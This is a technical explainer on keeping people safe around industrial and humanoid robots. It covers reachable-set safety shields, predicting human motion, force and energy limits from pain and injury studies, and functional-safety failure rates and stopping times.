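1. The learned controller chooses a goal for the robot's joints, for example five times a second. The shield plans an intended path toward that goal.
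2. The shield takes the next short step of the intended path, which may last only 4 milliseconds, and adds a fail-safe path on which the robot brakes to a standstill.
3. It calculates the reachable sets of every body part and every robot link, from the present until the robot would be standing still.
4. It checks whether any body part's set intersects any link's set during the same time interval.
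5. If there is no intersection, the robot takes the step. Otherwise it follows the last fail-safe path that the shield verified.

The robot takes the step only if *O*(body part) ∩ *O*(robot link) = ∅ for every body part, link and time interval, where *O* is the space that each could occupy during that interval. One possible intersection anywhere along the path is enough to reject the whole plan.

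Each check covers only the time until the robot's next standstill, but Thumm and Althoff show by induction that the protection lasts indefinitely. The robot starts at a standstill, which is a safe state. Suppose it has a verified fail-safe path at some later moment. If the next check succeeds, the robot takes one step and then has a new verified fail-safe path. If the check fails, the robot follows the path it already has. Either way, it still has a verified way to stop, so the same reasoning applies to every later step. The old fail-safe path remains valid when the person moves because the earlier check accounted for every position the person could reach before the robot stopped.

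The shield does not rely on the person or the learned controller to behave safely. It does not need to predict whether the person will turn around, hesitate or reach for the gripper. If the controller chooses a goal directly behind the person's head, the robot takes each step toward it only if it has a verified way to stop. This is a stronger safeguard than training the controller to avoid people, because even a well-trained controller may behave badly in an unfamiliar situation.

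The shield also allows people and robots to work much closer together than a fixed field does. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, write that methods based on reachable sets let a robot keep working with a person only about 0.2 m away, provided the system measures the person's pose continuously. (Their own version, SARA shield, also permits contact at low enough energy, but uses the same loop.)

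The shield still depends on the sensors, the brakes and its own software working correctly. The 2022 version assumed that the robot follows its planned path exactly, while the 2024 version allows for a bounded error. Both teams used motion capture, which often relies on markers attached to the body. If a factory system needed markers, wearing them would be another rule that people could break, although the researchers say that laser scanners or depth cameras would also work. The shield guarantees only that the robot will be standing still at the moment of contact, so a person can still walk into it.

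### The speed limit for hands

The proof also assumes a maximum human speed, which differs between the two versions of the shield. Thumm and Althoff assumed that no joint of the body moves faster than 2 m/s, while Thumm and colleagues assumed 1.6 m/s for every body part. Both cite the 2010 edition of ISO 13855, but that standard uses 1.6 m/s for walking and 2 m/s for a reaching hand or arm.

In 0.4 seconds, a hand moving at 2 m/s travels 0.80 m, which is 0.16 m beyond the edge of a set calculated with 1.6 m/s. In 0.1 seconds the error is 0.04 m, so it matters less for a robot that stops quickly. The ISO specification requires the higher speed at separations below 0.5 m, where the shield is most useful. The later proof is still valid, but it does not cover a hand moving at 2 m/s.

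This is easy to correct, because the shield works with any speed limit. But raising the limit by a quarter nearly doubles the volume that a hand could reach, so the robot would stop more often. Even 2 m/s is a convention for ordinary work, and someone who trips, or reaches out while walking, may well exceed it. The shield works whatever people do, as long as they move no faster than the limit, which software can't enforce.

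### Predicting where a person will be

The person's movement is the largest term in the worked example, so reducing it could save the most space. If a system measured that the person was standing still and set *Sh* to zero, *Sp* would fall from 1.05 m to 0.41 m. But a person who then started walking toward the robot at 1.6 m/s would reach it before it stopped. In 2026, several research teams published more careful ways to shorten the distance.

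In *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026) replaced the shield's worst-case estimates of where a person could be with predictions from camera images. A neural network uses the last two seconds of a person's movement to predict the positions of 13 joints over the next 0.4 seconds, and estimates how uncertain those predictions are. The researchers then used conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a predictor's past errors into a safety margin.

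The researchers first ran the network on recordings held out from its training. For each predicted joint position, they divided the actual error by the network's estimated uncertainty, then chose the score that about 99.99% of the recorded examples did not exceed. For a new prediction, they multiply this score by the estimated uncertainty to get the radius of a sphere around the predicted position. The sphere contains the joint's true position with a probability of at least 1 − ε, where ε is the accepted chance of a miss, here 0.01%.

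The median volume of the resulting sets was 0.090 m³, compared with 0.686 m³ for sets that assume movement at up to 2 m/s in any direction. To measure the danger of the misses, the researchers simulated the failed predictions 265 billion times at random positions around a robot. Four of these trials ended in a contact that the shield had wrongly ruled out. From this they calculated, with 99.999% confidence, that dangerous failures would occur at most 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour, or about once in a million hours.

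Collaborative robots commonly have to stay below one in a million per hour, so the predicted sets only just met the target. The worst-case sets caused no such contacts, and their upper bound was about six times lower, at 1.6 × 10⁻⁷. A more cautious calibration, which requires all the spheres in a prediction to be right at once, had the lowest bound, 1.9 × 10⁻⁸. Its median volume was still 40% below that of the worst-case sets, although its largest sets were bigger than the largest worst-case sets.

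These rates depend on the simulated conditions. The person was in the robot's path for only 2.3 minutes per hour, so someone who worked there constantly might face about 26 times the risk. The test movements came from a single person, and the researchers removed any that were faster than 2 m/s. They also tried the system on a real robot, which stopped in time in every test.

### What a 99.99% guarantee covers

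The prediction method again assumes that people behave typically. Its guarantee requires exchangeability, which roughly means that a new movement could just as well have come from the calibration recordings. The 99.99% is an average over all such movements, so it is not guaranteed for each person or each kind of movement.

Suppose one recorded movement in 10,000 is a sudden lunge, and the spheres contain every movement except the lunges. The system still achieves 99.99% coverage. In a factory where one movement in 100 is a lunge, the same system would fail on 1% of movements, always when the person was moving most dangerously. If someone's movements are unlike the calibration data, perhaps because he is injured or is teasing the robot, the guarantee provides no minimum protection. A worst-case set would still protect him as long as he stayed below the speed limit.

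Even ordinary differences between people may matter. Thumm, Frei and colleagues calibrated the system on half of one person's recordings and tested it on another person. The spheres missed 0.016% of the second person's joint positions instead of the intended 0.01%. The excess is small and could be due to chance, but factory workers probably differ from each other more than two participants in the same set of recordings do.

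A monitor checks for unfamiliar poses and movements. When it finds one, the system reuses its earlier predictions, although the researchers acknowledge that their calibration does not cover this reuse. In the test data, filtering out the unfamiliar inputs removed only 2 of the 436 failed predictions. The monitor apparently did not flag the inputs behind the other 434, so it cannot be relied on to detect when the guarantee doesn't hold.

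A designer could use the predictions more safely by planning the robot's route with them, while still allowing each step only if it passes a check against the worst-case sets. A bad prediction could then slow the robot down but would not make it less safe. The robot would have to keep a greater distance from people than with predictions alone, but it could route around them and stop less often than with the worst-case sets alone.

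### Using a person's acceleration

*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) uses camera data to estimate how a person is moving, including whether they are speeding up or slowing down. It compares this method with a conventional controller that always assumes the person is approaching at 1.6 m/s. With the paper's settings, the conventional controller limits the robot to about 0.56 m/s when the person is 1 m away and stops it at 0.49 m, even if the person is walking away.

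Their alternative is a control barrier function, a quantity that stays at or above zero as long as the system is safe. Here it is *h* = *dmin* − *C*, where *dmin* is the smallest gap predicted during an emergency stop and *C* is a minimum gap of 0.25 m. The controller may use only movements that keep the rate of change of *h* at or above −γ*h*, where γ is a positive constant. This lets *h* fall quickly when it is large but more and more slowly as it approaches zero, so the robot slows down or moves away before *h* becomes negative.

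In a simulation of just over four hours, the conventional controller completed 41 laps of a pick-and-place task, while the researchers' preferred version completed 789. The preferred version averaged 81% of the planned speed, compared with 15% for the conventional controller. However, it reached only 93% of the intended points along the path because it sometimes moved aside for the person.

Much of this gain comes from assuming that the person's acceleration will stay constant until the robot has stopped. If someone is standing still, the method predicts that they will stay still. With the researchers' settings, the robot could then approach at 1 m/s until it was 0.60 m away, whereas the conventional controller would require 1.48 m. If the person stepped forward at 1.6 m/s at that moment, the robot would need a gap of at least 1.23 m to stop in time, so the two would collide. The controller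 recalculates 500 times a second and may try to move the robot away, but it cannot exceed the robot's physical limits.

Something similar, though milder, happened in a test on a real robot. Parma and colleagues report that the robot was sometimes still moving toward the person when the separation was below the minimum, because the person approached too quickly for it to reverse in time. The robot was braking or starting to move away, and the researchers suggest increasing *C*. Their conclusion that the method mathematically guarantees safety is too strong, since the guarantee holds only while the person's movement stays close to the prediction.

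The fallback is also weaker than the one in Thumm and Althoff's shield. In 0.0004% of control cycles, which would be about seven an hour, the computer did not find a solution within the required 2 milliseconds, so the robot repeated its previous command without a check that it was still safe. Such a short repetition is probably harmless. When the shield has no newly verified plan, the robot follows a braking path that the shield has already checked.

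### Choosing a protective field from observed traffic

Designers can also take typical behavior into account without making safety depend on it. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026) used cameras to record where people went around two robot cells in working factories. In each cell, a laser scanner slowed the robot when someone entered a warning field and stopped it when they entered a smaller protective field.

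A large protective field lets the robot move fast, but people walking past often enter it and stop the robot. A smaller field reduces these stops but requires the robot to move more slowly or brake harder. The most productive size depends on how many people pass by, which the designer usually doesn't know when setting up the cell.

For each possible field, the researchers calculated the highest permissible robot speed from the usual distance formula, with a walking speed of 1.6 m/s. They then replayed the recorded movements to count how often each field would have stopped the robot, and recommended the field with the least production time lost to stops and slow running. In one cell the recommended distance was 1.435 m instead of 1.744 m, nearly 18% less. Productivity rose by an average of 9% across the two cells. The researchers regard this result as indicative because the sample is so small.

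Here the observed behavior affects only productivity. If people start taking a different route, the robot may stop more often, but the distance still protects anyone who approaches at up to 1.6 m/s. The camera is not used to stop the robot, and a safety engineer reviews the recommendation before anyone applies it. The smaller field is calculated from the robot's speed and braking, so an employer who later speeds up the robot has to enlarge the field.

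Fewer needless stops might also give workers less reason to tamper with the scanner, though the study did not measure that. Bajrami and colleagues found no companies beyond the first two that would try the system, partly because of data protection concerns. Those two were reluctant to change a safety design that had already passed its acceptance tests, since any change requires a new risk assessment. The researchers suggest choosing the field at the planning stage instead, although traffic can't be recorded before the cell is built.

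## Allowing contact but limiting the injury it can cause

A robot that always stops before a person can reach it is of little use for handing over parts or working right beside someone's hands. Power and force limiting permits contact and sets a maximum force, pressure or energy instead of a minimum distance. Allowing contact may also reduce tampering. Behrens and Pliske (2019), in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, argue that people have less reason to bypass guards when a robot does not restrict access to its work area.

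### Free contact and clamping

Hartmann and colleagues explain that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 distinguishes transient contact, in which the robot strikes a body part that can recoil, from quasi-static contact, in which it traps or crushes a body part that cannot.

These definitions combine how long the contact lasts with whether the person can move away. Kirschner, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets*, treat the two separately. They call the first half-second of a contact dynamic and anything longer quasi-static, and they call a contact constrained if something such as a wall holds the body part in place. If a robot presses a hand onto a table, the hand takes an initial blow and then sustained pressure, whereas a free hand moves away after the blow.

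Clamping is more dangerous than an impact because the body part cannot move away, and because the pressure can continue after the robot stalls, as it did in Michigan. People also tolerate brief forces better. Behrens and Pliske cite earlier research in which pain thresholds were significantly higher for impacts than for clamping.

### Where the limits come from

An annex to the 2025 standard lists force and pressure limits for 29 body regions. The limits are based on pain, which usually begins well before injury, and draw on a study at the University of Mainz. According to DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body*, the researchers tested 100 healthy people aged 18 to 66, of whom 57 were men and 40 were metalworkers. They tested 29 places on each person's body in three rounds. In the method described in DGUV's *Pain threshold map*, a machine pushed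 a rounded square plunger, 14 mm on each side, against the body with slowly rising force, and the subject pressed a button when it began to hurt.

The median pain threshold was 58 N at the pad of the index finger and 15 N at the chewing muscle. At the finger pad, the most sensitive tenth of subjects felt pain at 35 N or less, while the least sensitive tenth felt none below 102 N. A limit set at the median would allow contact that hurts half the subjects. Injuries were rare and minor, with 16 small bruises in 12,047 measurements. DGUV considers the thresholds a safe limit for clamping healthy people but warns that they do not readily apply to sick people. The study did not include children.

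The force rose slowly, so researchers can infer little from the results about sudden blows. Behrens and Pliske report that most limits in ISO's 2016 specification were provisional because no complete set of verified values existed. Between 2015 and 2019, the Fraunhofer IFF research institute ran three more studies, using the same kind of machine for clamping and a pendulum for impacts. The volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones so they would not tense their muscles before a blow, and said "stop" when one caused slight pain. The researchers did not test the neck muscle, because a load there could affect nerves that control vital functions.

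The standard needs both force and pressure limits because the same force hurts more when it acts on a smaller area. Behrens and Pliske give a rule equivalent to:

*F*(*A*) = min(*pA*, *F*max)

*A* is the contact area, *p* the pressure limit and *F*max the force limit. If *p* is 200 N/cm² and *F*max is 140 N, a contact area of 1 cm² allows the full 140 N, but an area of 0.1 cm² allows only 20 N. Hartmann and colleagues list rounded edges, larger surfaces and soft surfaces among the measures designers can use to make contact less dangerous.

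### From a force limit to a speed limit

A controller cannot directly set the force of a future collision, but it can set the robot's speed. To convert one into the other, the standard model treats the body as a spring. A force *F* that compresses a spring of stiffness *k* stores the energy *F*²/(2*k*). In a collision, this energy comes from the movement of the robot and the person toward each other:

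*E* = *F*²/(2*k*) = *μv*²/2

Here *v* is the speed at which they approach each other, and *μ* combines the mass of the body part, *m*H, with the effective mass of the robot, *m*R:

*μ* = *m*H*m*R/(*m*H + *m*R)

Solving for the speed gives *v* = *F*/√(*μk*).

Suppose the permitted force on the chest is 280 N, its stiffness is 25,000 N/m, the body's mass is 40 kg and the robot's effective mass is 15 kg. The force and stiffness give an energy of 1.57 J, which agrees with the chest limit of 1.6 J that Thumm and colleagues take from the final draft of the 2025 standard. The reduced mass is 40 × 15/55 = 10.9 kg, so the highest permitted speed is 280/√(10.9 × 25,000), or about 0.54 m/s.

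A person standing against a wall cannot recoil, so the calculation treats the body's mass as infinite. This raises *μ* to the robot's full 15 kg and lowers the permissible speed to 0.46 m/s. If the permitted force for clamping is also halved to 140 N, the speed falls to 0.23 m/s, less than half the speed permitted when the person is in the middle of a room.

Stopping the robot when it detects a collision does little to soften the initial blow. In the free-chest example, the modelled force peaks after about 0.03 seconds, but the contact reaction that Thumm and colleagues used takes up to 0.1 seconds. Stopping mainly limits the sustained pressure that follows, so the robot must already be moving slowly enough at first contact to limit the initial force.

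### Errors in the robot's mass

According to Thumm and colleagues, the final draft of the standard takes half the robot's total mass as its effective mass. They cite *Notion on the Correct Use of the Robot Effective Mass* (Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues, 2021) as showing that this is incorrect. The effective mass depends on the arm's posture, the direction of the blow and the part of the robot that makes contact.

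An error in the robot's estimated effective mass can make its speed limit too low or too high. If the robot in the chest example had an effective mass of 5 kg instead of 15 kg, it could safely move at 0.84 m/s. If its effective mass were 30 kg, moving at 0.54 m/s would produce about 350 N, a quarter more than the force limit. The same doubling of the robot's effective mass would raise the force on a free hand by only 1%, because the hand has a mass of only about 0.6 kg and is easily knocked aside, but the error matters far more if the hand is trapped.

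Thumm and colleagues also criticize a mode in the draft that, by their account, treats any contact as safe if the robot moves more slowly than 0.25 m/s. Citing clamping experiments by Kirschner's group, they say that heavy robots exceed the force limits at this speed. A robot's kinetic energy at a given speed rises with its effective mass. At 0.25 m/s, it exceeds the 0.49 J limit for a clamped hand if that mass is above about 16 kg, and the 0.11 J limit for a clamped face if it is above about 3.5 kg. The arm in the team's pendulum tests had an effective mass of 4.3 kg, so even a fairly light robot could be too fast at 0.25 m/s if it clamped someone's face.

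### Sharp edges

Edges and points cause injury at much lower energies. Kirschner, Micheler and colleagues (2024) could not run the usual experiments on volunteers for *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects*, so they dropped weights onto animal parts. They tested 351 impacts on pig dew claws, which resemble human fingers, and 117 on chicken drumsticks. The weights, from 0.5 to 8 kg, hit at 0.2 to 2 m/s and were tipped with a wedge, a pointed corner or a sheet 1.5 mm thick. A firm support held the animal part in place, so the tests represent clamping.

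The pointed corner cut pig skin at an average force of 496 N (standard deviation 391 N) and chicken skin at an average of 78 N. Human skin on the back of the hand is about 2.3 mm thick, compared with 1 to 6 mm for pigs and 0.6 to 1.5 mm for chickens. Heat treatment during slaughter also toughens pig skin, so the pig results may understate the risk to people. The researchers repeated each combination of weight and speed only three times and did no statistical analysis.

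Thumm and colleagues used the pig results to derive an energy limit of 0.02 J for a clamped hand hit by a corner, about one twenty-fifth of the 0.49 J limit for a blunt surface. This doesn't make the blunt limit wrong, because, as Kirschner and colleagues point out, the standards set their limits for contact areas of at least 1 cm² and advise designers to avoid edges and corners. The danger comes from applying those limits to a robot with an exposed edge.

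Very slow movement can make some pointed tools safer. Kirschner and colleagues chose a robot posture that reduced the effective mass at the tip of a screwdriver to 1.5 kg, then drove the screwdriver at 0.1 m/s into pig claws against a wall. The 16 successful hits left eight imprints but no cuts or deeper injuries. A circuit board moving at 0.2 m/s left an imprint in all 13 tests but did not break the skin.

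To test free contact, Kirschner, Yang and colleagues used two pendulums, one representing the robot and the other carrying a pig foot or claw that could swing away. They recorded 333 skin cuts and 19 deeper injuries to tendon or bone in 720 impacts. Most cuts happened at higher speeds, and the wedge and the sheet caused none below 0.5 m/s. At those lower speeds, the corner caused no cuts when the pendulum represented a lighter arm, but it cut the skin in 16.7% of impacts when the pendulum represented a heavier one.

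Kirschner and colleagues conclude that the masses and speeds that cause injury in free contact are more than double those for clamping. Thumm and colleagues cite the same study for a stronger claim, that serious skin injuries occur at speeds 5 to 20 times higher in free contact than in clamping. The pendulum paper does not state that range, and it advises against comparing its forces with those in the drop tests because the sensors differed. The evidence that clamping is worse is good, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

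### Checking every possible contact

Thumm and colleagues' SARA shield uses this difference to let the robot move faster. It keeps the verification loop of the earlier shield, but instead of rejecting every possible contact with a moving robot, it checks how much energy the contact could involve. For each robot link, body part and short time interval, the check works as follows:

1. The shield calculates whether the reachable sets of the link and the body part intersect. If they don't, no contact is possible and the interval passes.
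2. If contact is possible, the shield checks whether the robot could trap the body part against a fixed object, such as a table, or between two of its own links.
3. It rules out clamping if the gap is wider than the body part, if every point on the link is moving away from the opposite surface, or if the robot's design prevents those two links from trapping anything.
4. It calculates the robot's kinetic energy at that link and compares it with the limit for the body part, the shape of the link or tool, and the type of contact.

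If any interval fails, the robot follows its last verified fail-safe path. The shield also considers cases such as one hand lying on another on a table. It adds their thicknesses and, if the robot could clamp them, applies the lower of their energy limits.

The published limits for the hand show how much depends on the classification:

| Shape that hits the hand | Clamped | Free |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt surface | 0.49 J | 0.49 J |
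| Wedge | 0.05 J | 2.0 J |
| Pointed corner | 0.02 J | 0.375 J |
| Thin sheet | 0.11 J | 0.9 J |

In free contact, the shield allows a wedge to hit the hand with four times as much energy as a blunt surface, because the blunt limit comes from the pain-based standard and the wedge limit comes from visible damage to dead pig tissue. Dead tissue cannot feel pain, and Kirschner and colleagues say that it does not reliably show bruising. The limits for sharp shapes therefore offer some protection against cuts, but a blow within those limits could still hurt. A more cautious designer would use the lower of the sharp and blunt limits.

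The clamping check also needs a complete map of the fixed objects around the robot. If someone parks a heavy cart beside the robot, the shield may treat a clamping hazard as free contact and allow too much energy. The steel pole in Michigan was this kind of hazard. The shield takes its body measurements from the 95th percentile of the population. Thumm and colleagues assume that someone will inform the system when an unusually large person works beside the robot, but this is itself a rule of interaction that people can forget to follow.

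### How well the shield performed

To test the robot's productivity, Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, for three minutes each. They then simulated a robot moving among the recorded people under different safety methods. The table shows how much of its path the robot completed with a blunt tool, compared with a robot running at full speed without protection.

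| Method | Path completed |
|---|---|
| Stop whenever someone is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% |
| Earlier shield, which stops before any contact | 59.2% |
| SARA shield, treating every contact as clamping | 82.3% |
| Speed limit based on effective mass, assuming a stationary person | 83.4% |
| SARA shield with both types of contact | 92.6% |

The result for sharp tools was almost the same, at 92.5%. The gain from classifying contacts is surprising for the blunt tool, because its published limits are the same for both types of contact. The special rule for several touching body parts may explain some of the gain. The robot was stationary during the recordings, so people could not react to its movements, but a test with a moving robot gave similar results. SARA shield completed 93.7% of the path, compared with 55.9% for the earlier shield.

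The team tested safety separately. To test clamping, they had the robot press against a force-measuring instrument, using four tool shapes and settings for five body parts, with five repetitions of each combination. None of the 100 measurements exceeded its limit. The researchers entered the person's position by hand so that the shield would detect clamping. The test therefore shows that the robot slowed down enough after detection, but not that the shield would detect clamping from sensor data.

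To test free contact, the robot hit pendulums weighing between 1.1 and 6.1 kg, with energy limits from 0.1 to 0.7 J. The pendulums never gained more energy than the limit allowed. This is better evidence about the energy that reached the pendulums than about the robot's own energy, because a pendulum may take up only part of the energy of the robot that hits it. Thumm and colleagues nevertheless treat the result as confirmation that the robot's own energy was below the limit. Neither experiment tested whether the limits prevent injury.

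### People who move into the robot

SARA shield assumes that people do not actively move into a hurtful contact, meaning that the person and the robot never approach each other faster than the robot itself is moving. Thumm and colleagues note that most other power and force limiting methods make the same assumption. The shield allows for the person moving at up to 1.6 m/s in any direction when it calculates whether contact is possible, but leaves out the person's speed when it calculates how hard the contact could be.

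In the chest example, the robot is allowed to move at 0.54 m/s. If the person walks toward it at 1.6 m/s, they meet at 2.14 m/s. The spring model then gives a force of about 1,100 N, four times the limit, and sixteen times the energy of a collision at 0.54 m/s. The model is probably inaccurate at such high forces, but the collision would clearly be much harder than the designer intended.

Slowing the robot further cannot solve this problem. Even if the robot stood still, the same model would give a contact force of more than 800 N for someone who walked straight into it at 1.6 m/s. A designer who added the person's full speed to the calculation would find that no robot speed is permissible. Power and force limiting therefore protects people who are inattentive, stand in the wrong place or leave a hand in the robot's path. It does not fully protect someone who trips and falls onto the arm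 or lunges past it for a dropped part, although ISO 12100 counts reflex reactions as foreseeable.

The designer can still make such a collision less harmful. In the spring model, reducing the stiffness to a quarter with padding halves the force at any given speed. If the sensors can measure approach speed, the robot could also slow down or stop when someone approaches fast, so that it adds nothing to the impact. A blunt, padded robot at a standstill is not much more dangerous than other equipment in the room.

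### Measuring the force on an installed robot

Calculated limits depend on estimates of mass and stiffness, so someone has to check them on the finished installation. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition requires integrators to measure forces and pressures during contact and describes how in an annex. DGUV's *Correct evaluation of collaborative robot safety* (2021) also calls for an instrument that measures force and pressure, and IFA has built a test bench that simulates collisions between people and robots.

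The tester first has to identify where the robot could hit or trap someone and which body parts are at risk there. Thumm and colleagues used an instrument that can imitate the stiffness of different body parts. The tester sets it up for the relevant body part, places it in the robot's path and runs the robot into it at working speed. The tester then compares the highest force in the first half-second with the transient limit, and any force that remains with the lower limit for sustained force. A pressure measurement shows whether the force is concentrated on a small area.

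The result applies only to the installation as tested. A new gripper, a heavier workpiece or a higher speed can change it. Kirschner and colleagues write that measuring requires expensive equipment and leads to long production stoppages whenever the application's parameters change. This gives employers a reason to skip the repeat test, much as awkward guards give operators a reason to disable them. DGUV's leaflet on collaborative robot systems says nobody should be able to deselect or change the safety limits in a way that creates a hazard.

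A force-limiting robot is not enough by itself to prevent injury. Hamrikova, Hartmann and colleagues (2026), in *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration*, report that a chess-playing robot broke a seven-year-old's finger at a tournament in Moscow, although the supplier said that it had a force-limiting mode and should have stopped on contact. Hamrikova and colleagues blame an inadequate risk assessment, a rigid gripper and the lack of sensors to detect people. The limits in the standard would also have been a poor guide, since they come from tests on adults.

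### A knife in the gripper

A force limit cannot make a cutting robot safe. Bressler (2021), in *Are Collaborative Robots Really Safe and Easy to Use?*, explains that a limit sensitive enough to keep a knife from injuring a worker would also keep the robot from doing its job. If 2 cm of a blade touches the skin along an edge 0.01 mm wide, the contact area is 0.002 cm². A pressure limit of 200 N/cm² would then allow a force of only 0.4 N, about the weight of a 40-gram object. That limit comes from tests with much blunter shapes, so the exact figure means little, but any useful cutting force would be far too high.

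Force limits can still help when a robot is carrying a blade but not cutting with it. Hamrikova and colleagues describe experiments in which the German Aerospace Center (DLR) had robots drive screwdrivers, knives and needles into soft biological material. Without collision detection, the tools penetrated deeply. When force and speed limits were active, the researchers observed no injuries. DLR still concluded that tools for collaborative robots should not have sharp edges.

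Bressler says a cobot with a knife needs additional guarding, which largely removes the advantage of using a cobot. Separation monitoring could instead stop the robot before anyone reaches the blade, but a person could still cut themselves on the stationary blade, so the robot would also have to cover or retract it whenever someone came near.

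## Making the stop dependable, and what to do when stopping is unsafe

The distance and speed limits described so far protect people only if the robot slows down or stops when it should. A sensor can miss someone, a controller can freeze, and the contacts of a switch can weld together. Functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with such failures, lets a designer estimate how often the protection will fail. It usually relies on the assumption that a stopped machine is harmless. That is true of most robot arms, but not of a walking robot or a car in traffic.

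### Detection, evaluation and reaction

Engineers often divide a safety function into three parts. Detection registers that someone has crossed a light curtain or pressed a stop button, evaluation determines the response, and reaction stops the machine. Ding and colleagues at Siemens illustrate this with the company's published example of an emergency stop. The button belongs to the detection part. A fail-safe controller, an industrial computer that checks itself for faults, does the evaluation, and the reaction part is a pair of contactors, heavy-duty switches that cut the power to the motors.

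Each part has an estimated rate of dangerous failures, those that would keep the machine from stopping on demand. Faults that stop the machine needlessly don't count. All three parts must work for the machine to stop, so their rates are added together. The table gives the rates in failures per hour, under the two standards machine builders use for this calculation.

| Part | ISO 13849-1 | IEC 62061 |
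|---|---|---|
| Detection | 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.19 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Evaluation | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Reaction | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ | 7.30 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Total | 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.24 × 10⁻⁸ |

The ISO total is one dangerous failure in about 136 million hours, or 15,500 years of continuous running. That is too long to test, so engineers calculate the rate for a contactor from data such as how many switching operations it can survive and what share of its failures are dangerous. For the same two contactors, one standard gives a rate five times as high as the other, so only the order of magnitude means much.

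ISO 13849-1 sorts the results into performance levels from a to e. Level e, the highest, requires fewer than 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. Level d requires fewer than 10⁻⁶, the one-in-a-million target that the camera-based predictions of human movement only just met. The Siemens example is well below the limit for level e. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 sets out functional safety requirements in more detail than the 2011 edition and aligns them with the current versions of both standards.

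### Faults, resets and tampering

The motors in the Siemens example lose power if either contactor opens. If one welds shut, the other still stops the machine, but it no longer has a backup. The controller therefore monitors whether both contactors respond, so that someone can replace a faulty one before the second fails. Such checks catch at least 99% of dangerous failures here, a share called the diagnostic coverage. The stop button also has two channels, which the controller's input module compares.

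A second contactor doesn't help if the same cause disables both, such as an overheated cabinet or a manufacturing defect. The IEC 62061 calculation assumes that 10% of dangerous failures are of this kind. Under this assumption, duplicating a part reduces its rate of dangerous failure at most tenfold, for example from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ per hour, however good the checks are.

A machine should not restart just because its light curtain is clear, since someone may still be inside. In a test cell that Ding and colleagues built, the stop stays in force until an operator has removed its cause and acknowledged the stop on a control panel. The controller cannot detect whether the operator looked inside first. Someone who presses reset out of habit while a colleague is still in the cell defeats the protection, so with a manual reset the safety envelope still depends slightly on people following the rules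 of interaction. A sensor covering the cell floor would remove most of this dependence.

Failure rates also leave out tampering. In the German survey, safety professionals estimated that people disable safeguards on 27% of machines, at least for some tasks. A bridged gate switch never sends a stop signal, however reliable the contactors are. In many plants, tampering probably makes the stop less dependable than using level d instead of level e would.

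### Three ways to stop

EN 60204-1, the European standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three stop categories. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under power and then cuts the power. A category 2 stop also brings the machine to rest under power but leaves the power on.

Category 0 is the easiest to make dependable, because the machine needs no computer, sensor or electricity to stay stopped. Ding and colleagues call such machines fail-passive. The 2025 robot standard also defines a monitored standstill, in which a robot stays still with its power on while a safety function checks that it doesn't move. If an arm moves, the controller can still cut the power and let the brakes hold it, but this doesn't work for a balancing robot, which needs power to stay upright.

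### A robot that needs power to stand

A walking humanoid falls over if someone cuts its power, and the fall can injure a person nearby. Its safe state is a balanced standstill, which lasts only as long as its balancing software keeps working. In August 2026, Ding and colleagues reported how far ordinary functional safety could be applied to one such robot, a Unitree G1 EDU.

The robot walked between two workstations along a conveyor, picking up a one-inch cube and putting it down. The conveyor closed off most of the cell, and a light curtain guarded the open side. When someone interrupted the curtain or pressed the emergency stop, a fail-safe controller sent a wireless stop command to a program on the robot's onboard computer. That program signaled the walking software to bring the robot to a balanced halt.

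Everything up to the point where the command leaves the controller consists of certified components, and established methods are enough to assess it. The researchers consider components of this class capable of level e, although they have yet to calculate the failure rate for their own cell. They could not certify what happens on the robot. Its onboard computer is ordinary hardware with no safety rating, and nobody has established how often the balancing software fails dangerously. This software takes the place of the two contactors, so the cell as a whole has no failure rate at all. (The robot also has a laser scanner that stops it near obstacles, but the researchers left this out of their safety argument because its reliability is unknown.)

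Braking harder can also make the robot more dangerous. An abrupt halt may tip it over by disturbing its balance more than the controller can correct. With both feet on the ground, the robot can stop quickly, but with one foot in the air it first has to finish the step. Once it has stopped, a software fault, a lost sensor or a shove could still topple it. The light curtain doesn't keep anyone out, so a person who has just walked through it may be standing where the robot would fall. For now, the researchers suggest limiting its walking speed and adding physical protection against falls.

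They also mention a monitor that learns to predict whether the robot can still stop safely, and triggers the stop before it is too late. This might prevent some falls, but the monitor learns from data and doesn't by itself provide a certifiable failure rate. Stopping can also leave a job in an uncertain state, such as with the cube half gripped, and the same can happen when an AI agent is stopped mid-task.

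### How long the humanoid takes to stop

The researchers combined data sheets, settings and measurements to estimate the time that each stage takes.

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| The light curtain detects the person | 11 ms |
| The signal enters the controller | 4–10 ms |
| The controller processes it | 15–40 ms |
| The command travels over the wireless link | 30–39 ms, with a cutoff at 192 ms |
| The robot receives the command | 5–20 ms |
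| The robot comes to a balanced halt | 300–1,000 ms |

Ding and colleagues give a worst case of about 1.1 seconds, which is the sum of the longest times, assuming the wireless link takes 39 ms. But the link can take up to 192 ms before a watchdog timer treats the connection as lost, which raises the total to about 1.27 seconds. A walking person can get about 25 cm closer in the extra time, so a designer placing the light curtain should use the longer total.

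The researchers then interrupted communication in four ways, such as switching off the wireless access point and disconnecting an antenna, with three trials of each. The robot reached a stable standstill in all 12 trials, after 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. The trials show that the mechanism works, but they are weak evidence about its reliability. Even a robot that fell in one stop out of five would have about a 7% chance of completing 12 trials without a fall. Performance level e concerns failures many orders of magnitude rarer than that. The researchers left the false alarm rate and a full set of stopping distances at different speeds to a later study.

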